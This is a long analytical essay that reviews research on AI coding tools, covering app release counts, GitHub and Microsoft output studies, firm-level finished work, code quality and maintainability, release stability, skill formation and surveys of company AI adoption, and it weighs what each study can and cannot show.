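Counts of released software don't depend on developers' estimates of their own speed, which can be wrong. In 2025 the programmer Mike Judge asked where all the new AI-made software was. If the tools let people build programs several times faster, many more new programs should have appeared.

The lack of a software boom could have meant that the tools don't speed up coding (D3), or that they produce a lot of extra code that is held up before it reaches users (D4).

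### New apps, but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues counted the apps that first appeared each month in four marketplaces, up to May 2026. They used regular snapshots of the catalogues because a current list would omit apps that the stores had removed.

| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
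| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge (mainly desktop software) | – | Little change |

Neither of the big phone app stores had a boom in new apps at the start of 2025. Apple's numbers rose sharply during that year, as interactive agents came into wide use, and faster still in early 2026. New Chrome extensions began increasing in 2024, perhaps because they are simple enough for autocomplete to make a difference. The timing suggests that agents caused much of the increase but doesn't prove it, since some of the new apps may exist only because customers wanted AI products.

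People don't seem to use the extra apps much. The economists added up the downloads (or, for Apple, the ratings) that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024, while Chrome's kept falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

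The additional apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but people never find them because their attention is limited. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations. Demirer and colleagues reject a third, that people are switching to small apps that suit them better, because they think such apps would reach at least a modest audience. That conclusion is a little too strong for Apple's store, where an app with a hundred satisfied users might well have fewer than ten ratings.

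These figures also cover only new apps. They wouldn't change if AI helped a bank fix bugs in an app that millions of people already have, or helped a company build a program for its own staff. The new software Judge was looking for did arrive, much of it after early 2025, but by early 2026 it hadn't led people to use new apps more.

### How the gain shrinks between code and release

To see what happens to the extra code, the same three economists followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. They worked out when each person adopted a tool from traces such as a Copilot subscription in 2022, an instruction file for Claude Code or a pull request from an agent. They then compared the change in each adopter's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption with that of a matched developer from a year earlier. The delay keeps the initial burst of experimentation from inflating the result.

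| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | About +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

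The last column adds the effects together because developers usually keep their older tools when they take up newer ones. For commits, the running total is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% after adding interactive agents and 180% after adding autonomous agents. But the adopters of 2022 and 2025 were different people, so the economists didn't observe the 180% increase in any single group. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish a release themselves.

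The top row is the least informative because agents write wordier code than people do. Wordiness can't explain the whole pattern, though, since the same decline from top to bottom appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Smaller commits don't explain it either, since the average commit didn't shrink.

Adopters may simply have been entering a busy period. The two coding tools without AI help show how well the matching prevents this bias. A paid GitHub account had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%, some of which may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if all of that rise were bias, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain. Adopters and their matches had also followed similar paths before adoption, and the autocomplete estimate is consistent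 with the 26% from Cui and colleagues' randomised trials.

Data on people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch also support the result. Their gain in commits shrank and levelled off during 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. A busy spell that began in the spring wouldn't produce this pattern. The sharp rise is also field evidence that the tools were improving fast (C2).

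The 30% figure for releases is less reliable than the 180% figure for commits. To measure releases, the economists took the projects a developer had contributed to in the past 12 weeks and counted how many published a release that week. A developer who contributes to more projects is therefore credited with more releases, including some that her colleagues would have published without her, which makes the gain look too big. The count also leaves out the size of each release, which makes the gain look too small. If a library's website goes from five fixes in each monthly release to ten, its borrowers are better off but the count stays the same. It's unclear which problem matters more.

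Results for releases also vary by tool. Claude Code's adopters had 29% more releases, while adopters of Copilot's interactive agent and Codex had 1% and 0.2% more, increases that are indistinguishable from zero. The economists can't tell whether the difference arose because Claude Code was better or because its users were. For most outcomes, the averages are also skewed towards developers who had been doing little. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active, so 62% is a better guide to the effect on a full-time professional.

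All of this evidence comes from public projects, so it leaves out companies' private software, which is a large part of the industry. According to internal GitHub data for November 2025, the public traces identify only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents, though they capture 73% of the agent use by the people they identify.

The effect on code output is much smaller across all developers, including those who hardly use AI. *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%. The paper mostly predates the agents.

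### More merged changes at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents in early 2026 and found a 24% rise in merged pull requests. A merged pull request has been through the project's process for accepting changes, so the rise consists of changes that projects accepted.

The researchers predicted what adopters would have done without the tools. They compared engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot's command-line version between 5 and 11 January with a sample of colleagues who never used either. They used 15 months of earlier records to work out how the two groups' output normally moved together, then predicted the adopters' output after January from the non-adopters'. The 24% is how far the adopters' actual output exceeded that prediction. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, and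 found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%.

Everyone at Microsoft had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, including an agent mode, so the 24% is a gain on top of older AI tools. The gain over having no AI could be larger.

The researchers also compared engineers with themselves. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call this an association because people may use agents most in weeks when their work happens to suit them, so daily use won't necessarily bring a 50% increase.

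A similar worry applies to the main estimate, because engineers tended to try the Copilot tool when people around them did. Their odds of trying it were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues who shared their manager's manager were using it than if none were. Adopters were therefore clustered, and a cluster may have been about to finish a big product anyway. The October check makes a longstanding difference between the groups unlikely, but it can't rule out one that began in January for some other reason.

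Merging a change doesn't make it valuable to customers. One engineer said the agents let her make changes she would never have attempted, such as splitting a "huge test project into five separate files". Her colleagues may well appreciate that, but customers wouldn't notice it. The researchers acknowledge the difference between merged changes and customer value, and they disclose that their employer sells AI tools.

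### Finished work at 718 companies

The best evidence on what companies get from the extra code comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The paper's August 2026 version covers about 300 million events, such as commits, meetings and completed tasks, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

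The economists compare firms that adopted AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. A firm has to get a new tool through security checks, legal approval and a pilot, and the time this takes varies a lot. The economists argue that the delay has little to do with how fast the firm was going to grow, which would make the firms still waiting a fair comparison.

AI assistants, the older tools that suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

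Chen and Stratton found only a small increase in finished work, which could easily be chance. They measured it using Jira, a program in which many firms list their tasks and mark each one as resolved once its code is in use. The result was similar for larger pieces of work, such as a whole new feature, which have their own entries. For agents, they can rule out a rise of more than 12%. A model that predicts how long each task would take an engineer showed no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have meant that the same number of entries contained more work.

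Agents may still have increased finished work, since a true gain of 5% or 10% would fit the data. For a firm with 100 engineers, a 10% gain is like getting ten more engineers for the cost of the tools. But the study shows that much of the additional code didn't turn into completed tasks. Pull requests rose by 23% and finished work by 12% at most, so even in the best case, finished work grew only about half as much as pull requests.

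Its estimates are also averages over whole firms, including engineers who ignored the new tools. This helps explain why its gains in code are so much smaller than those on GitHub, where Demirer and colleagues looked only at people known to have adopted the tools. The two studies' estimates of the increase in finished software differ, but they measured different things in different places. In both, the gain in finished software is far smaller than the gain in code.

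Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In one interview, a junior engineer described a project where only one senior colleague was allowed to approve changes and could look at the junior's work about once a week. Writing code faster on that project would only have left more changes waiting for review.

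Reviewers also asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no bigger, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the study. This points to poorer drafts, because a larger volume of good code would lengthen queues without giving reviewers more to object to in each change. Pipeline Mag adds that some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would also produce more objections.

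Other figures on review times come mostly from companies with something to sell. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high use of AI. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that in Faros data from March 2026, the median review took more than five times as long. But the average review time only about doubled, so the larger figure isn't a reliable measure of the typical delay. A 2025 Jellyfish talk at AI Engineer, a conference for people who build with AI, had reported more pull requests and less time to merge them. Autonomous agents then accounted for less than 0.2% of pull requests, so perhaps reviewers could still keep up.

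The paper is still changing. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes a 14 November version, which has data up to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. He reads it as further support for the view that people can't review code as fast as AI now writes it. The main finding therefore seems to have held, though the exact estimates may have changed.

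### No detectable fall in employment

Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms cut staff after adopting agents. They estimated a firm's total workforce from LinkedIn profiles and its engineering staff from the number of people active in Jellyfish's data. They found no significant change in either. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but among engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

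The first of these is reassuring about the firms as a whole. The second is compatible with a lot of harm, because a firm with 1,000 engineers could have lost 130 of them without contradicting the study. The comparison would also miss any cut that every firm made at once, for instance if they all stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve. So mass job loss (part of C4) had not appeared at these firms by March 2026, and we would need economy-wide figures to say more.

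### How much a bottleneck can take away

Large gains in coding speed can produce small gains in software because coding is only part of a developer's work. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them coding and the other 28 on reviews, meetings, testing and deciding what to build. If AI makes her three times as fast at coding, her usual week's code takes four hours and her whole week's work takes 32. In 40 hours, she can do 40/32 = 1.25 times as much.

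This assumes that every piece of software needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Sometimes one can partly replace the other. For example, a developer might build three versions of a page and keep the best, instead of sitting through another design meeting. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another. A standard formula for the gain in total output is

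*U* = [*b* × *g*^(*s* − 1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1/(*s* − 1))

where *b* is coding's share of her time before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding becomes and *s* is the elasticity. It assumes that she can move the hours she saves to whatever needs them most. With *b* = 0.3, as in the example:

| Elasticity (*s*) | Coding is three times as fast | Coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.25 | 1.43 |
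| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1.39 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.25, she would cut her coding from 12 hours to about 6.3. She would then produce 58% more code and 20% more of everything else, which together would raise her total output by 28%. If the elasticity is below 1, her gain is limited even if code is instant and free.

In an early trial by Peng and colleagues, freelancers completed tasks at a rate 126% higher with Copilot. By the same calculation, that would mean about 20% more finished work for someone who spends 30% of her week coding, if finished work requires coding and her other tasks in fixed proportions.

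The figure of 0.25 is an estimate by Demirer and colleagues, but it comes from a different kind of model. Theirs has six layers, from lines of code up to releases. At each layer, people combine what comes up from the layer below with their own effort. If output at one layer grows *G* times, the next layer's output grows by a factor of

[0.75 × *G*^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

In the formula, −3 follows from an elasticity of 0.25, and 0.75 reflects how much each layer depends on the one below. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives 54% more files and, when repeated for each layer up to releases, 9% more releases. The economists measured 51% more files and 10% more releases.

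The fit is less impressive than it looks, because they chose both numbers to match the same data. They call the model highly stylised and treat the result as suggestive. The model also holds people's effort at each layer fixed, whereas in *U* a developer can reallocate her time. If she couldn't, tripling her coding speed in the example would raise her output by 12%, not 28%. So 0.25 is a reasonable value to try in the formula for *U*, but nobody has measured it for that formula.

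The layered model is less accurate for agents. Interactive agents multiplied lines of code by 8.4, from which the model predicts about 9% more releases, but releases rose by 20%. The economists attribute the difference to agents also helping with later stages, such as putting commits together and explaining a change to the reviewer. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, which is hard to explain unless they help directly with pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move as the tools take on more of the work.

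### Could AI do the reviewing?

If AI could review code in addition to writing it, total output should rise by more. Suppose the developer in the example spends 8 of her 28 non-coding hours on review, and AI makes her three times as fast at that too. If her tasks stay in fixed proportions, her total output would be 1.5 times what it was without AI, instead of 1.25 times. If coding and review both took no time, it would be 2 times, compared with 1.43 times if only coding took no time.

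Many companies have started using AI agents to review code those agents wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on such reviews, and 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some caution.

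Jellyfish tried an AI reviewer called Bugbot on its own engineers. Its users more than doubled their pull requests, and reviewers asked them for 39% fewer changes, which is some evidence that an AI can catch faults before a person has to. But their pull requests were 82% smaller than those of other engineers, so part of the doubling may come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. People still had to approve the pull requests, and these took longer to get through, which the company thinks is because there were twice as many to review.

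An AI reviewer is also likely to miss some faults. Suppose the request to fix a library's due dates doesn't say whether to use the borrower's time zone or the library's. An agent that guesses wrong may write good code for the wrong rule, and a second copy of the same model, reviewing that code against the same request, could easily make the same guess. A librarian would spot the mistake at once. Review is partly meant to check whether the team asked for the right thing, so the reviewer has to know something the author didn't.

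Some obstacles aren't technical. If a company lets only one senior engineer approve changes, a better AI reviewer won't shorten her queue until the company changes that rule. Once review gets faster, another step will slow the work down. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more. She said that verification, review and security do, and also mentioned the automated systems that build and test each change.

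Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI learns to write code that needs less checking, or takes over more of the later stages. That seems likely, given how much more of the work the tools have taken on since 2022. Firms can also remove the bottleneck much more cheaply by checking less, but then any faults in the extra code reach users.

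## Whether the code and the skills behind it hold up

Step D2 of the dismissal view is that checking AI's output takes as much work as the tool saves. METR's trials tested this over a few hours, because timing stopped once a change had passed review. A fault that the reviewer misses, or code that works but is hard to alter, may not take up anyone's time until months later.

"Quality" covers at least five things. For the fix to the library's due dates, they would be:

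- **Defects:** some borrowers still see the wrong date.
- **Security:** the new page lets a stranger see what other people have borrowed.
- **Complexity:** the fix works, but a developer needs an hour to follow it.
- **Ease of later change:** the library opens a branch in another time zone, and someone has to alter the same rule in six files.
- **Stability in service:** the release takes the website down for an afternoon.

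Researchers often measure code complexity because a program can score it automatically. Users never see this complexity, and it matters mainly because it is thought to make later changes slower and mistakes more likely.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of a file of instructions for Cursor in the project. It used difference-in-differences to compare these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file. Quality was measured with SonarQube, which scans code without running it, counts warnings about possible bugs, security holes and poor style, and scores how hard the code is to follow.

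In the first month, the adopters added nearly four times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, and made 55% more commits. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that there was no significant gain in either measure. Code quality didn't return to its old level, and on average after adoption, projects had 30% more warnings and 42% more complexity, with standard errors of about 7 and 8 percentage points.

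A larger project naturally has more warnings. When He and colleagues allowed for the growth in code, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from the added code, and only the higher complexity suggests that the code itself was different.

Messier code seems to have cancelled only part of Cursor's speed gain. The researchers used a second model to estimate how one month's code quality affects the next month's output. By its estimates, complexity would have to rise to about four times its old level to cancel the gain, or warnings to about six times. The measured 42% rise in complexity would reduce the next month's new code by only about 22%.

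He and colleagues suspect the gain lasted only two months because many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into its limits and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor files, but this is weak support because a project is by definition active in those months. If they are right, the length of the gain mostly reflects how long people put up with the tools of 2024 and early 2025.

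### Adding agents to a project

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) is a follow-up on autonomous agents by three of the same researchers. It dated adoption by a project's first pull request from an agent, usually in spring or summer 2025, and analysed projects that already used an AI editor such as Cursor separately from those with no trace of one.

| Average change after adopting agents | No AI editor (401 projects) | AI editor already in use (117 projects) |
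|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that had no AI editor before adoption were still adding far more code than expected six months later, so speed gains from AI tools don't always end after two months, as Cursor's did. Projects that already had one gained little at first, and by the sixth month their commits were about 35% below the level the model predicted.

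The evidence in the right-hand column is weaker than in the left. It comes from 117 projects and only 73 comparison projects. The projects with editors were also far more popular, averaging about 8,100 stars (GitHub's "likes") against 1,500, and a big project may be slower to accept changes from anyone. Their complexity was already unusually high two months before they first used an agent, so the agent can't have caused it. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning". The rise in complexity among projects without editors is better evidence, and it is close to the rise after Cursor.

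### A trial in which strangers change the code

A high complexity score only predicts that later changes will be slow. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured those changes directly in an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. The experiment took place in late 2024, before agents were common.

In the first stage, 76 people added a feature to a small Java website for finding recipes. Those who liked working with AI used it, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the others worked without it. In the second stage, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it, without AI and without having met the author. For example, they had to make the website's search handle the cost of a recipe too.

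The people who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who inherited code written without AI took 173. The difference could easily be chance, since the interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished code was almost identical in quality, at 8.49 and 8.44 on the ten-point CodeHealth scale, and automatic tests covered almost the same share of it. When the original author was a habitual AI user, the later code scored about 0.1 points higher, a small but fairly consistent effect.

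This trial is the most direct test of whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change, and it found no sign of that. But the interval is too wide to rule out a slowdown that a company would care about, since 38 minutes is 22% of the control group's median. Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second stage never submitted a valid solution, and many of those who did had to estimate their working time because they had taken breaks. The lead author works for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, though he has no obvious reason to want AI-assisted code to score well.

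The randomisation also covers only the second stage. It ensures that neither kind of code went to better developers. In the first stage, people chose whether to write with AI. If the AI users were unusually careful, their care could have hidden a weakness in the tool.

### Why the trial and the field studies can both be right

The amount of code is probably the main reason the results differ. Borg and colleagues asked every participant to build the same feature, and the median AI user added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median participant without AI. In the projects that adopted Cursor, the amount of new code first rose sharply. A developer might find each AI-written file as easy to change as any other and still lose time because there are so many more files. A few participants in the Borg trial also added a lot of code. One added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large styling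 library, to a system of about 2,500 lines. The code scored well for quality, but someone would still have to maintain it.

Time also matters, because the trial covered one change by one person, whereas a project accumulates hundreds, and each can make the next a little harder. Most people in the trial used Copilot or a chatbot, while the Cursor projects had a tool that could edit many files at once. This might explain why complexity rose in those projects even after allowing for their size.

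The problems found in the field studies could also have a cause other than AI. A team may adopt a new tool because it is about to build something ambitious, and ambitious software is complex with or without AI. Matching on past activity can't fully remove this selection effect.

These studies provide little evidence about security. SonarQube's warnings include security holes, but the published totals combine them with all the other warnings. Earlier experiments tested whether AI leads developers to write less secure code. He et al. describe the results as mixed, and the experiments mostly tested tools that predate agents.

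### Stability in service

Users notice failures in running software more than complexity, and the best-known evidence on these failures is a survey. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that teams with higher AI use delivered changes faster but had less stable releases, meaning more of their changes failed or needed urgent repair. A year earlier, according to TechTarget (2025), AI use was associated with both slower delivery and less stable releases. Nathen Harvey of DORA told the magazine he wasn't surprised that speed improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

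These are correlations. A team whose managers demand speed above all else may adopt AI early and also release carelessly, and its software would have been unstable even without AI.

Newer figures are hard to use. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post about a later DORA report, gives a 60% rise in monthly incidents and a 242% rise in incidents per pull request. Both can be true of the same teams only if the number of pull requests more than halved, yet the post says the teams were getting more done, so the figures presumably come from different samples. The post also mentions a model in which the share of changes that fail rises only from 5% to 6%, but if a team also goes from 100 changes a month to 150, its monthly failures rise from five to nine.

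A company may therefore need better safeguards even if AI's code is no worse than code written by people. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality and reliability controls after AI helped it more than double the number of code changes it merged each month.

Teams show signs of adapting. CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, analysed 22 million runs of its customers' checks from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that the main versions of projects were passing their checks more often after a five-year low, and that developers were fixing broken versions sooner. Most teams still weren't delivering faster. Passing a check doesn't prove that the software works for its users, but the recovery is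 a reason to doubt that DORA's 2025 result describes a permanent drawback of AI.

### When repairs use up the hours saved

How much later trouble would it take to make D2 true? Suppose a small team spends 100 hours a month writing code. AI cuts this to 70 hours, but review takes 10 hours longer, so the team is 20 hours ahead. Now suppose each month's code needs *r* more hours of repair in every later month than the team's own code would have needed. In month *n* the team is looking after *n* − 1 earlier batches of AI-written code, so

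hours gained in month *n* = 30 − 10 − *r*(*n* − 1)

If *r* is 2, the gain shrinks by two hours every month. It reaches zero in month 11, by which time the team has saved 110 hours. After that, the team loses more time to AI each month than it saves, and by month 21 it has lost all 110 hours.

| Extra repair per batch, hours a month (*r*) | Monthly gain reaches zero | Total saving used up |
|---|---|---|
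| 0 | Never | Never |
| 1 | Month 21 | Month 41 |
| 2 | Month 11 | Month 21 |
| 5 | Month 5 | Month 9 |

A trial that ended after a month would find the same 20-hour gain in every row.

The result also depends on how long the code stays in use. If the team replaces each batch after *L* months, extra repairs level off at *rL* hours a month, and AI keeps saving time as long as *rL* is less than 20. If *r* is 2, for example, AI saves time on code that lasts less than ten months. Later repairs hardly matter for a prototype that the team will throw away in three weeks, but even a small *r* could cancel the time saved on a bank's payment system that will run for 20 years.

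Nobody has measured *r* directly. The best guess from Borg and colleagues' trial is zero or slightly below, since the people who inherited AI-assisted code were, if anything, faster. The unfavourable end of their interval is a 22% penalty. If a batch normally needs five hours of changes a month, that penalty would make *r* about 1.1, and the monthly gain would be gone by month 20. So the trial doesn't support D2, but it doesn't rule out D2 coming true within two years.

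The example adds the whole team's hours together, but the person who saves time is often not the one who loses it. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Some of that fall may come from extra work that earlier AI use created, but people may also have become more realistic, or different people may have answered.

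### What people learn when AI writes the code

Developers take longer to review and repair code when they understand it less well. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether using AI reduces understanding among people learning something new. In the study, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

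The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and whose fellowship programme supported Shen. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. It was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

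People used the assistant in very different ways, which the average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
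| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI and were no slower. Those who handed everything over to the AI saved a few more minutes but missed most of the learning. The groups were tiny, though, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with, so telling the others to do the same might not raise their scores as much as the table suggests.

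The researchers, like METR, had trouble stopping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and warnings reduced this only to about 25%. They switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

A quiz a few minutes after the task is weak evidence about skills a year later. Developers also don't need to remember a library that AI can handle for them, just as few remember how to manage a computer's memory by hand. The weakness at finding errors is harder to dismiss, because people need that skill to check AI's work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant, but they didn't test agents.

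There is less evidence over longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper attributes this difference to contestants having to qualify for these competitions on their own ability, which favours people who use AI alongside practice and excludes those who use it instead.

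Competitive programmers are an unusual group, and employers have no comparable record of their staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only in small groups. Usage data cover millions of people, it notes, but show only what they produce with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper therefore doesn't treat the experiments as proof that AI is eroding skills across the profession.

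## Whether organisations that adopt AI gain from it

Repairs, slower reviews and lost skills burden the whole organisation, often long after an AI tool has saved a developer time. Step D4 of the dismissal view is that organisations see no net gain from AI. The best evidence on software teams comes from Chen and Stratton's company records, which showed much more code but little or no more finished work. Most other evidence covers all kinds of AI, from chatbots to factory robots, so it is only indirect evidence about coding tools.

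### Access, use, dependence and profit

An insurer has access to AI as soon as it buys Copilot licences for its 100 developers. It uses AI once the developers start opening the tool. It depends on AI if their work would stall without the tool, as might happen to the developers who turned down METR's trial because they were unwilling to code by hand. It profits only if AI earns or saves more than the insurer spends on licences and on reviewing and fixing the code.

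Staff use of AI, official adoption and profit don't always go together. An MIT project found that staff at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions, according to Fortune (2025). A company can depend on AI without profiting from it. If every insurer cuts its costs with AI and competition forces them all to cut prices by the same amount, customers get the gain, but any insurer that stopped using AI would have higher costs than its competitors.

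Few studies measure dependence on AI directly, but most companies don't seem to depend on it yet. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. Census Bureau figures published by the National Academies show that 71% of firms that have replaced tasks with AI have replaced only a small number.

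### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of how many companies use AI differ by more than a factor of ten. This is partly because use has grown, but the wording of the question also matters a great deal.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked American businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A plumber who has a chatbot write his adverts could reasonably have answered no to the old question but would have to answer yes to the new one. The reported share of businesses using AI rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to 18% that December. Poleg, who tracks the series, warns against reading the whole increase as growth in AI use.

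There is now a year of comparable figures from the new question. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was just over 21% in the second quarter, according to TechInformed, and about 25% by December 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

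*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of American firms using AI at 78% in November 2025, when the Census Bureau's figure was 18%. The researchers showed senior executives a list of technologies, including text generation, image processing and robotics, and asked which ones their firm was using. A list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, and the Census question covers only the previous two weeks. Differences in the kinds of firm surveyed can't explain the whole gap, because the Census figure is only 50% to 60% even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

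| Who answered | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, mid-2025 (Federal Reserve) | Producing goods or services with it | About 9% |
| US businesses, winter 2025–26 (Bonney and colleagues) | Any business function | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by number of employees | Any business function | 32% |
| US executives, November 2025 (Yotzov and colleagues) | Any technology on a list | 78% |
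| US employees, August 2026 (Gallup) | At least a few times a year | 53% |
| The same employees | At least a few times a week | 32% |
| The same employees | Daily | 16% |

Neither figure measures whether anyone gained from AI, although people can quote the 78% to argue that it has taken over or the 16% to argue that it is a fad.

### The claim that 95% of company projects failed

The statistic quoted most often in support of D4 comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. The report opens by stating that, despite $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI, "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Journalists often turned this claim about organisations into one about projects. In its early coverage, Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority stall. According to Wiblin,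 who examined the claim for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the figure spread widely and contributed to a fall in technology shares.

PPC Land reports that the researchers looked at over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune instead reports 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Conference attendees aren't a random sample of managers, and companies seldom publish how much money a particular project made.

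The 5% seems to be the share of organisations that had put "enterprise-grade" systems into production. These systems are more specialised than a general chatbot. Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* says that of every 100 organisations, 60 had considered such a system, 20 had piloted one and 5 had put one into production. The 95 that supposedly got no return therefore include 80 that had never run a pilot. Of the 20 that had, 25% went on to production. The rate was higher for general chatbots, which more than 80 organisations had tried and about 40 had deployed.

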